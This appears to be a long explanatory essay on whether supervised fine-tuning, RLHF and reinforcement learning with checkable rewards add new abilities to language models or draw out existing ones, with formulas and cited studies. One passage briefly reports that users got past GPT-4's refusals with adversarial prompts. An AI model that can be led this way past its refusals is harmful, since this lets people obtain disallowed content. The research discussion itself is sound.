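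Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard practising for a test as cheating. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had done it were better prepared, but the organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train.

The reply has some force because an equal-practice comparison covers one kind of task at a time. Suppose a newer model has practised a thousand kinds of tasks and an older one has practised none. On each task, a little practice might bring the older model up to the newer one's level, and a researcher would then find no underlying difference. Yet the newer model could do all thousand tasks immediately, while the older one would need a thousand rounds of training and might forget earlier tasks as it learned new ones. For most users, the newer model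 would be more capable. But we can't tell from practised tasks whether it would also do better on a task that neither model had practised.

Giving the models equal practice also doesn't show whether the older ones learned something new or began to use abilities they already had. On MMLU, the cloze results favour the second explanation, because the older models did about as well as the newer ones when they didn't have to choose a letter. There was no similar check for GSM8K, and 600,000 mathematics problems are enough to teach a model a lot of arithmetic.

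## What supervised fine-tuning changes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used SFT to give their models practice, so how much arithmetic the older models could have learned from it depends on what SFT can change. A common view is that SFT mainly changes how a model presents what it learned in pretraining. This view fits training on a thousand chat examples well, training on worked solutions less well, and training on unfamiliar facts hardly at all.

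### The loss and a single update

The quantity that SFT minimizes is called the loss. Li and Liu write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of example prompts and responses, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for the whole response. The logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term for each token.

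Suppose the example response to the pencil question is "17 × 24 = 408, and 408 − 59 = 349." The training software runs the model on the prompt and response together and looks up the probability of each response token, given the tokens before it. Each token adds minus the natural logarithm of its probability to the loss, so the first "408" adds 0.69 if its probability is 0.5, 4.6 if it is 0.01, and 0.01 if it is 0.99. The software then calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the step. A small change in the correct token's score affects the loss in proportion to one minus the token's probability, so tokens that the model already predicts confidently have little influence.

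The model never attempts the question during this update, and nothing checks its arithmetic. The loss also treats "408" the same way it treats "and". An update that makes "408" more probable may have improved the model's multiplication, or it may have stored this one product. We can't tell which from the formula, so researchers have looked inside fine-tuned models and tested them on material not in the examples.

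### Wrappers around old abilities

Nobody knows exactly which procedures pretraining produces in a real language model. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by using very small models with known tasks. They made some with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into network parameters. They trained others from scratch on tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs in strings from an artificial grammar.

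In the main experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count the a's in a string, with varying amounts of practice at other letters. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count the b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a's, so the model could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one. Given a string with four a's and seven b's, a model that did this would answer five.

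When only 0.1% of the counting practice in pretraining had involved b's, the fine-tuned models generally did well only on strings with this regularity, and their accuracy at counting a's collapsed. From their answers, the models appeared to have lost one ability and gained another. Jain and colleagues argue that the models had instead learned a "wrapper", a small transformation added on top of the old ability. They checked this in several ways because each method of looking inside a network has known weaknesses.

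One method was pruning, or deleting parts of a network. The researchers searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve the model's counting of a's. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and weakened the new one. Deletion can't build a counting procedure, so the procedure must have survived fine-tuning. The search used examples of the old task, but choosing so few neurons probably adds too little information to explain the recovery.

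The researchers also trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's outputs, to predict the number of a's. In most conditions the probes could still predict this number, even though the model no longer gave it as its answer. A weighted sum is too simple to do the counting itself, so the fine-tuned model was evidently still computing the count. Probing can't show whether the model uses the count, but the pruning result suggests that it did, since removing a few neurons made the count reappear in the answers.

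Finally, the researchers retrained the models on the old task. Models with plenty of earlier practice at both letters recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with very little practice at b's, where the wrapper was clearest, took about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count only b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's. So the models recovered the covered ability faster than the control learned it from scratch, but in the hardest case they took only about a third fewer steps.

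Jain and colleagues took small models that could write children's stories with plot twists and fine-tuned them to stop writing the twists. One of these models still produced twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control model whose pretraining stories had none. Both were then trained to write twists. After 30 steps, the first model included them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 44%. The first model learned faster, as we would expect if it still had the ability. However, nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, so each may come from very few stories.

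Jain and colleagues used learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, as is common in practice. The higher of the two sometimes disrupted the old computation, so we shouldn't assume that old abilities would survive longer fine-tuning or higher learning rates. Even when an old ability survives, the model may have learned the new one during fine-tuning. Some models with more practice at counting b's learned to count them properly, and Jain and colleagues conclude that this happened during fine-tuning because the models' accuracy had started low.

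In larger models, researchers can't list the procedures, but they can compare a model's internal activity before and after SFT. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) did this for models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. In the largest model, the similarity between the base and fine-tuned versions stayed above 0.98 through most of the layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last one. This is roughly what we would expect if SFT had added thin wrappers. But the measure uses an average over all the tokens in each text, so a change in how the model handles one digit of a sum would barely affect it.

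Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on mathematics, updating only some layers. Training the middle layers gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for the same method applied to every layer. Training only the top or bottom fifth gave worse results. So the layers that SFT changes most don't seem to be the most useful ones to change, at least for mathematics.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also found changes in the middle layers. It traced the connections that mattered most for a task and found that fine-tuning mainly added and removed connections in those layers, which looks more like rebuilding mechanisms than adding a thin wrapper around them. But the analysis kept only the top 5% of connections, so a connection could count as "added" after a small rise in importance. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) cites earlier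 work suggesting that fine-tuning often modifies existing mechanisms rather than replacing them. That seems to fit the evidence better than the claim that fine-tuning always adds a thin wrapper.

### A skill in 8,500 parameters

The part of a network that has to change can be very small. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on 13 classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They then took the original pretrained model and copied into it a few of the fine-tuned parameters:

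$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a list with a 1 for each parameter to copy from the fine-tuned model and a 0 for each one to leave unchanged, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Copying at most 0.01% of the parameters, fewer than 8,500 numbers, carried over more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The grafted model scored 92.4% on film reviews, against 92.3% for the fully fine-tuned one, and 84.7% against 88.0% on judging whether a sentence answers a question. Guessing would score about 50% on the second task, so the grafted model kept about 91% of the improvement over guessing.

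Fine-tuning may change a model only slightly, but that doesn't show that the model already had the skills and fine-tuning just activated them. A small change can supply something essential. For example, someone who knows nine of the ten digits of a phone number can't make the call until they learn the last one.

The 8,500 parameters can also store a substantial amount of information. At 32 bits each, they can hold 272,000 bits, and the choice of which 8,500 to copy out of about 85 million can encode another 125,000. The total is about 50 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 words of English. Training surely uses much less than this, but the region is large enough that it could hold a good deal of new information.

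Panigrahi and colleagues searched for the region after fine-tuning, using the fine-tuned values and the task's own data, so the search could draw on everything the model had learned. Experiments that train only a few random parameters are a stricter test, because those parameters are chosen in advance. The region was also this small only after one type of training. With AdamW, a very widely used training algorithm, no such small region worked well unless the researchers penalized how far the parameters moved. Still, the grafts do show that the new skills relied heavily on the pretrained network, because 8,500 numbers can't process English on their own.

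### Does SFT teach only style?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that SFT teaches mainly style. It proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which says that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, a few examples should be enough for that later training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 prompts and responses, mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, with no reinforcement learning.

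Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged its responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that more varied prompts and better responses helped, while adding more examples of the same kind made little difference.

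This is good evidence that a small dataset can turn a base model into a useful chatbot. It is weaker evidence about capabilities, because the prompts asked for things like travel plans and parenting advice, where presentation can strongly influence the judges.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed how misleading human ratings of a model's answers can be. The study fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses to a wide range of prompts. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Where ChatGPT used a list, the imitation model did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model. One of its answers about machine learning matched ChatGPT's structure and confident tone but was completely wrong. Its scores on tests of knowledge and programming did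 not improve, and some fell.

On Natural Questions, a test of facts about the world, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20. Broad imitation training lowered this to 15, but training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs like those in the test raised it to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is mainly a lightweight way to get a model to extract its own knowledge. I would put less weight on these particular numbers, because the test requires an exact match with the reference answer.

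A chatty answer can fail that test even when it is factually correct. Some of the drop in scores after broad imitation, and some of the rise after targeted training, may therefore reflect a change in style rather than knowledge.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with clearer right answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the GSM8K copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's response in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24%.

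About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as $P \propto D^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. That improvement is strong evidence against the claim that a handful of examples is enough for every task. It doesn't establish that the extra examples taught a new ability, since a model that already solves a problem in four attempts out of ten might need thousands of examples to become reliable.

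Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the hypothesis to allow for this. They ask how long the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task would be if it could use the pretrained model. The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or new parameters it contains. In their version of the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one with a pretrained model.

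A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such a program, none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did not do substantially better. To check that the programs were eliciting ability gained in pretraining, the researchers also tested a network with random parameters. With the 7-billion-parameter version, their best program reached 67.6% after pretraining but only 1.1% with random parameters, so pretraining was clearly essential.

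Post-training still added something. No program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried got the pretrained version of another model, SmolLM3, above 58.4% on GSM8K, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. Part of the reason may be that its post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. The researchers' method makes the hypothesis measurable, but it gives only an upper limit on the program length needed, because a shorter or better program may exist that nobody has found. A short program can also contain something new, as when a one-line prompt defines an invented operation, so a low number on their measure means that little information was missing, rather than none.

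Other recent work also separates style from reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) attributes much of the difference between base and chat models to a small set of stylistic tokens, but finds that reasoning may be less superficial. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model learned how to lay out a solution through SFT, and its reasoning improved in the reinforcement learning that followed. The SFT examples taught only form, so they could hardly have taught the model to reason.

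### Learning new facts

Facts make a cleaner test than reasoning because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact. For example, a model can't derive that HP:0001251 is the identifier for ataxia (a loss of coordination) in a standard medical vocabulary if it has never processed that pairing.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 such pairs. The model got 2.8% of them right at the start and 71.9% after 20 passes through the data. Before training, the researchers had sampled 50 answers for each term and counted a fact as latent if at least one was right. Random guessing among the vocabulary's 18,961 entries would pass this test about 0.3% of the time.

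The model learned latent facts after 2.9 passes on average and the others after 11.4. Well-documented terms were also easier to learn, but after the researchers allowed for this, latent knowledge still raised the rate of learning by a factor of about 2.6. By the end, the model had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the rest. Fifty samples can miss a very weak association, so some facts in the second group may have been latent too, but it is hard to believe that most were. SFT can evidently add new knowledge, though more slowly than it strengthens knowledge the model partly has.

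In a second vocabulary, the researchers trained the model on 400 pairs and tested it on 379 held-out pairs that it had previously got wrong. The model got only 22 of these (5.8%) right at any point, and nearly all of them were latent. The training data didn't include those identifiers, so this looks like elicitation. The 5.8% may be an overestimate, because the researchers tested the model after each of the 20 passes and counted a fact if the model got it right once. Training also disrupted some existing knowledge. Of 43 pairs in this vocabulary that the model had known beforehand, it got 24 wrong at some point.

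Accuracy on recent events is a less reliable sign that a model has learned new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3 8B's training data ended. Fine-tuning the model on multi-step questions that contained no news raised its accuracy on direct questions about these events from 8% to 32%, so either it could guess many of the answers or it already had some of the information. They also found that the fine-tuned model was better than the base model at learning the new facts and using them.

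Gudibande and colleagues warn that teaching a model unfamiliar facts may also teach it to guess. If the examples contain confident answers to questions the model has no information about, the loss favours answering confidently regardless of what information the model has.

### Where the examples come from

Li and Liu point out that the SFT loss is the same regardless of who or what wrote the examples, and argue that the source of the examples determines what SFT can add. Suppose a developer samples 100 answers to the pencil question from the model, keeps the 40 correct ones and trains on those. The developer has added only information about which answers were right. The model could already produce every example, so any improvement on that question is elicitation, even under a small sampling budget.

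Examples written by a stronger model or a human expert can contain methods that the model being trained would almost never have found by itself. Li and Liu compare a response's probability in the examples with its probability under the base model. They place the boundary between elicitation and creation where the base model's probability is close to zero, because training can no longer work by amplifying something the model already does. We have to compare kinds of solution rather than exact wordings, because almost any particular 100-token response has a tiny probability.

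Training on a stronger model's outputs does not always make a model more capable. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly picked up its style but not its knowledge. In Wang and Heckel's tests, however, models trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions kept their lead when every model got the same practice. This is probably because a worked solution includes intermediate steps that a model can reuse on new problems, while a chat response may contain little more than conclusions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers' shift from prompting models to reason towards fine-tuning them on written-out reasoning, which builds the ability into their parameters.

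Changes in layout, tone and stopping point are therefore mostly elicitation, and so is better recall of half-known facts. Identifiers the model had never processed are new knowledge. Counting the a's and adding one is a trivial new skill built on an ability the model already had. Gains in mathematics from thousands of worked solutions probably combine elicitation with new learning. To estimate how much of each, a developer could sample the base model many times on new problems before SFT and check how often it reaches solutions like those in the examples.

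## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

SFT can teach a model methods it would hardly ever have found by itself, if an expert or a stronger model wrote the examples. In RLHF, the model being trained usually writes the responses, and people only judge which ones are better. This suggests that RLHF selects among behaviours the model already had, and most before-and-after tests support that view. A well-known formula also seems to prove it, but the formula only establishes a weaker claim.

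### From comparisons to a reward

The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. In the first, about 40 contractors wrote example responses for SFT. In the second, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, many from customers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$.

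Every ranking breaks down into pairs. For a pair in which the contractor preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the reward model's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap in reward between two responses into a predicted chance that a person would prefer the first. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these predictions.

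The reward model learns what people choose, which may not be what is correct. Suppose one response to the pencil question is just "349" and another is a friendly, fully worked solution that ends with the wrong answer, 339. A contractor who checks the arithmetic will prefer the first, but one in a hurry may not. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted 72% of choices by contractors whose rankings they had trained on and 70% of choices by other contractors.

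In the third step, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. People do not rank responses during this step. OpenAI's run used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts.

### The KL penalty

A language model trained only to maximise the reward could drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

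The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training, then for a given prompt

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two possible responses, each with a probability of 0.5. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. But if they start at 0.99 and 0.01 and training swaps them, the divergence is 4.5, because making a rare response common increases it sharply. Giving any probability to a response that had none would make the divergence infinite.

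Training then tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT.

### The ideal result

We can work out exactly which model would maximize this quantity if training were perfect. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts by writing both terms as one sum over responses:

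$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by the total, $Z$, so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the sum turns the objective into

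$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Training can't affect the first term, since $Z$ depends only on the starting model and the rewards. The second term is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the ideal result.

For example, if three responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so the least likely response has become the most likely.

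*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward acts as evidence about which responses are good. The formula also gives the reward gap between two responses in terms of $\pi^*$ and $\pi_0$, because $Z$ cancels out. Direct preference optimization uses this to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

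For two responses $a$ and $b$, the formula implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}\, e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}.$$

Suppose $a$ starts with a probability of 0.001 and $b$ with 0.5. For $a$ to overtake $b$, its reward must be higher by more than $\beta \ln 500$, or about $6.2\beta$. The probability of $a$ rises smoothly as the reward gap grows, but the more common response switches from $b$ to $a$ at this threshold. Someone who looked only at the most likely response would think that the model had suddenly acquired a new behaviour.

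### Does RLHF only select?

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) concludes from this kind of formula that RLHF does not fundamentally extend a base model's capabilities. If the base model gives a correct line of reasoning a probability of zero, multiplying that probability by any finite number leaves it at zero.

That is true, but it rules out almost nothing, because language models give nonzero probability to a vast number of token sequences. The size of the multiplier matters more. With $\beta$ at 1, a gap of 6.2 means the reward model predicts that people will prefer the rare response 99.8% of the time. With OpenAI's $\beta$ of 0.02, the gap needed is only 0.12, which corresponds to a 53% preference. A gap of 1 would multiply the ratio between two responses' probabilities by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. At that setting, the ideal result could be full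 of responses that nobody would ever have obtained by sampling the starting model. Li and Liu accordingly say that RL mainly reweights existing behaviour when the penalty is strong, and they use the formula to define four regimes by how easily the starting model reaches the behaviour.

A better argument for the selection view is that training can reward only responses that the model produces. OpenAI's run produced about eight responses per prompt. A kind of response with a probability of 0.001 would turn up about 256 times in the run, often enough for training to reinforce it. One with a probability of one in a million would probably not turn up at all. But these figures apply only to a fixed model. As training changes the model, behaviour that was once extremely rare can become common in stages, provided each stage earns more reward than the last. RLHF could create a capability in this way,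 although I know of no clear demonstration that it has done so with human preferences.

In real training, one response also often crowds out another that is equally good, whereas the formula says the two should keep their original ratio of probabilities. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which RLHF made responses more repetitive even when many different ones were valid, and it attributes this to maximizing average reward itself. A response that comes up more often also gets reinforced more often, so a small lead can grow. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept declining without a KL penalty. The penalty preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training problems, and the paper's theory implies that it can hold back learning if the starting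 model is weak.

The penalty may not help much. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. At the same distance from the starting model, the penalty raises the reward model's score but doesn't produce more of what people want. For InstructGPT, however, Ouyang and colleagues got poor human ratings with the penalty coefficient $\beta$ at 0 or 2, and the best ratings with values between about 0.01 and 0.02.

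Finally, the formula treats every prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one kind of prompt can therefore improve or worsen the responses to another.

### InstructGPT and GPT-4

The early evidence on RLHF is now mainly of historical interest, but OpenAI published more detail about its models then than most companies do today. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples, the figure fell to 71%. So a good prompt could provide some of the benefit of RLHF, but not all of it.

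The benchmark results were mixed. This table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with examples in the prompt. The last column is for a version that kept training on pretraining text during RLHF.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
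| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

RLHF started from a slightly different model than the SFT model in the table, so the difference between those columns only approximates the effect of RLHF. Still, a further loss of 8.5 points in translation, on top of the five lost in SFT, is hard to dismiss. Researchers call such losses an alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the tax as a current problem and defines it as the pretrained model's score on general tests minus its score after safety training.

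These scores don't show whether the model lost the ability to translate. The tests compare its wording with reference answers, and the evaluation cut off each response at the first line break. A model that had learned to give fuller answers could score lower even if it understood French just as well as before.

In the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover. Mixing in enough pretraining text restored them. The penalty probably fell short because it covers only responses to the training prompts and doesn't directly stop the model from changing on other kinds of text. The losses would then come from parameter sharing, which the ideal formula leaves out.

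OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability.

Scores on single exams moved much more. Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, while the AMC 12, a school mathematics competition, rose from 20% to 32%. The first exam had only 30 questions and the second 25, so these changes amount to four fewer correct answers and three more. The average gives each of these exams as much weight as a medical test with 1,080 questions, on which the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance.

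The prompts included solved questions with explanations, so the base model could tell what to do without RLHF. The comparison is therefore good evidence that RLHF neither added nor removed much exam knowledge, but it is a poor guide to how much RLHF helps someone who just types a question. OpenAI left out the essay questions because the base model would have been at a disadvantage, so the result doesn't cover writing.

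GPT-4's base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score, although OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained the test questions. Post-training also made the model's probabilities less reliable. When the base model gave an answer a probability of 80%, it was right about 80% of the time, but after post-training its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely. Reweighting would tend to have this effect, because a probability multiplied by a reward factor no longer estimates how likely the answer is to be right.

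### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Few newer comparisons isolate RLHF. Developers usually release a base model and a finished one, which differ by everything done in between. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which compared such pairs from Meta, warns that they combine the effects of RLHF with those of instruction tuning, safety filtering and format changes. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) names OLMo as an exception, since its developers release a version from each training stage.

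*Rufus-Air* provides the cleanest recent comparison, reporting test results from just before and just after RLHF, the final stage of training. This stage used no new human judgments. Instead, an openly available reward model scored the responses, with a deduction for length. On Arena-Hard v2, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of an early GPT-4, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult requests and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The score for following precise instructions rose from 80.0 to 80.7, and the 2025 AIME score stayed at 90.0. Scores on two of three web-search tests hardly changed, and the third fell by 2.6 points.

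This fits the GPT-4 result well, as in both cases people liked the responses better and mathematics changed little. The gain in creative writing may not be new ability either. The original developer's post-trained version of the same base model scores 60.3% on that test, so RLHF may have restored an ability that Rufus-Air's earlier stages had suppressed.

Keeping the side effects small depended on carefully selecting and filtering the prompts. When the developers used the same set of prompts without filtering, the model got noticeably worse at coding and at following instructions. A different set with more varied tasks harmed scientific reasoning, because the reward model could not score the responses reliably. The final scores alone are therefore not evidence that RLHF is inherently harmless.

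Ettinger and colleagues' preference tuning of Olmo 3 also improved chat quality and left MMLU almost unchanged, but it raised the AIME score. Their method trains on a fixed set of response pairs, which need not come from the model, so it could teach the model more than training only on its own responses would.

Reinforcement learning itself does not seem to cause the alignment tax. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics left scores on six other benchmarks essentially unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. That experiment based the reward on correct answers rather than human preferences, so it can't rule out a tax caused by the preferences.

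### Skills or propensities

RLHF most obviously helps models follow instructions, hold conversations and refuse some requests. Each behavior involves both a tendency to attempt something and the skill to succeed at it.

RLHF seems mainly to have changed the model's propensity to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what a list in a short program was for. GPT-3 answered about half the time, and otherwise might continue the text as if writing a multiple-choice quiz. InstructGPT answered such questions more reliably, though its published answer was not quite right. It could also follow instructions in French, although over 96% of its training prompts were in English. RLHF can hardly have taught it French, but apparently made its tendency to follow instructions general enough to extend to French.

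InstructGPT performed worse when a request combined several conditions, such as ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It attempted these requests but failed, which suggests that it lacked the necessary skill. RLHF is poorly suited to teaching this skill because the reward model has to recognize when a response succeeds. Rufus-Air's RLHF stage left out complex instructions because its reward model could not reliably judge whether a response met all the conditions.

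In conversation, similarly, stopping after the answer instead of also writing the user's next line is mostly a habit, while following an instruction from five messages ago takes skill. In Rufus-Air, the score on a test of long conversations rose from 31.1 to 55.8 during a separate stage of reinforcement learning on instructions, well before RLHF. In that stage, an AI judge checked responses against a written list of requirements.

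RLHF can change what a model does without reducing what it can do, and offensive text is the clearest example. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at writing both respectful and offensive text on request. When told to be respectful, it averaged 0.20 on an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for GPT-3. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it averaged 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

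OpenAI later trained GPT-4 to refuse such requests. It responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but users could still get around the refusals with adversarial prompts, so the model still had the ability.

Judging when to refuse is closer to a skill, because a model that refuses everything has not learned it. An early version of GPT-4 gave a general outline of how to make a bomb but declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes. The later version refused the first request and answered the second. To train it, OpenAI had GPT-4 classify responses according to a written set of rules, for example as a proper refusal or as disallowed content. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. GPT-4 could do this classification without extra training, so it already had much of the judgment it needed, but it could not have worked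 out from pretraining text which requests OpenAI wanted it to refuse.

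## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

RLHF, which rewards a model for responses that people seem to like, hardly changes scores on mathematics tests, while RLVR, which rewards correct answers, raises them substantially. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved greatly on the AIME without any worked solutions to copy. Researchers agree that RLVR makes correct answers much more frequent, but they disagree about whether a trained model can solve anything that its base model couldn't have solved with enough attempts.

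### Counting success over many attempts

A single-attempt score isn't enough to settle this, because it barely distinguishes a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts from one it never solves. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%.

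In practice, researchers don't know the 1% and have to estimate pass@k from samples. They draw $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem, then average over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ would all be wrong. Suppose 3 of 256 answers are right and we want pass@64. The fraction is 0.42, so the estimate is 58%. Treating 3/256 as the model's true success rate would give 53%, and that shortcut is too low on average. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for a single problem is always 0 or 1, so the right-hand end of a pass@k curve depends heavily on luck with the rarest successes.

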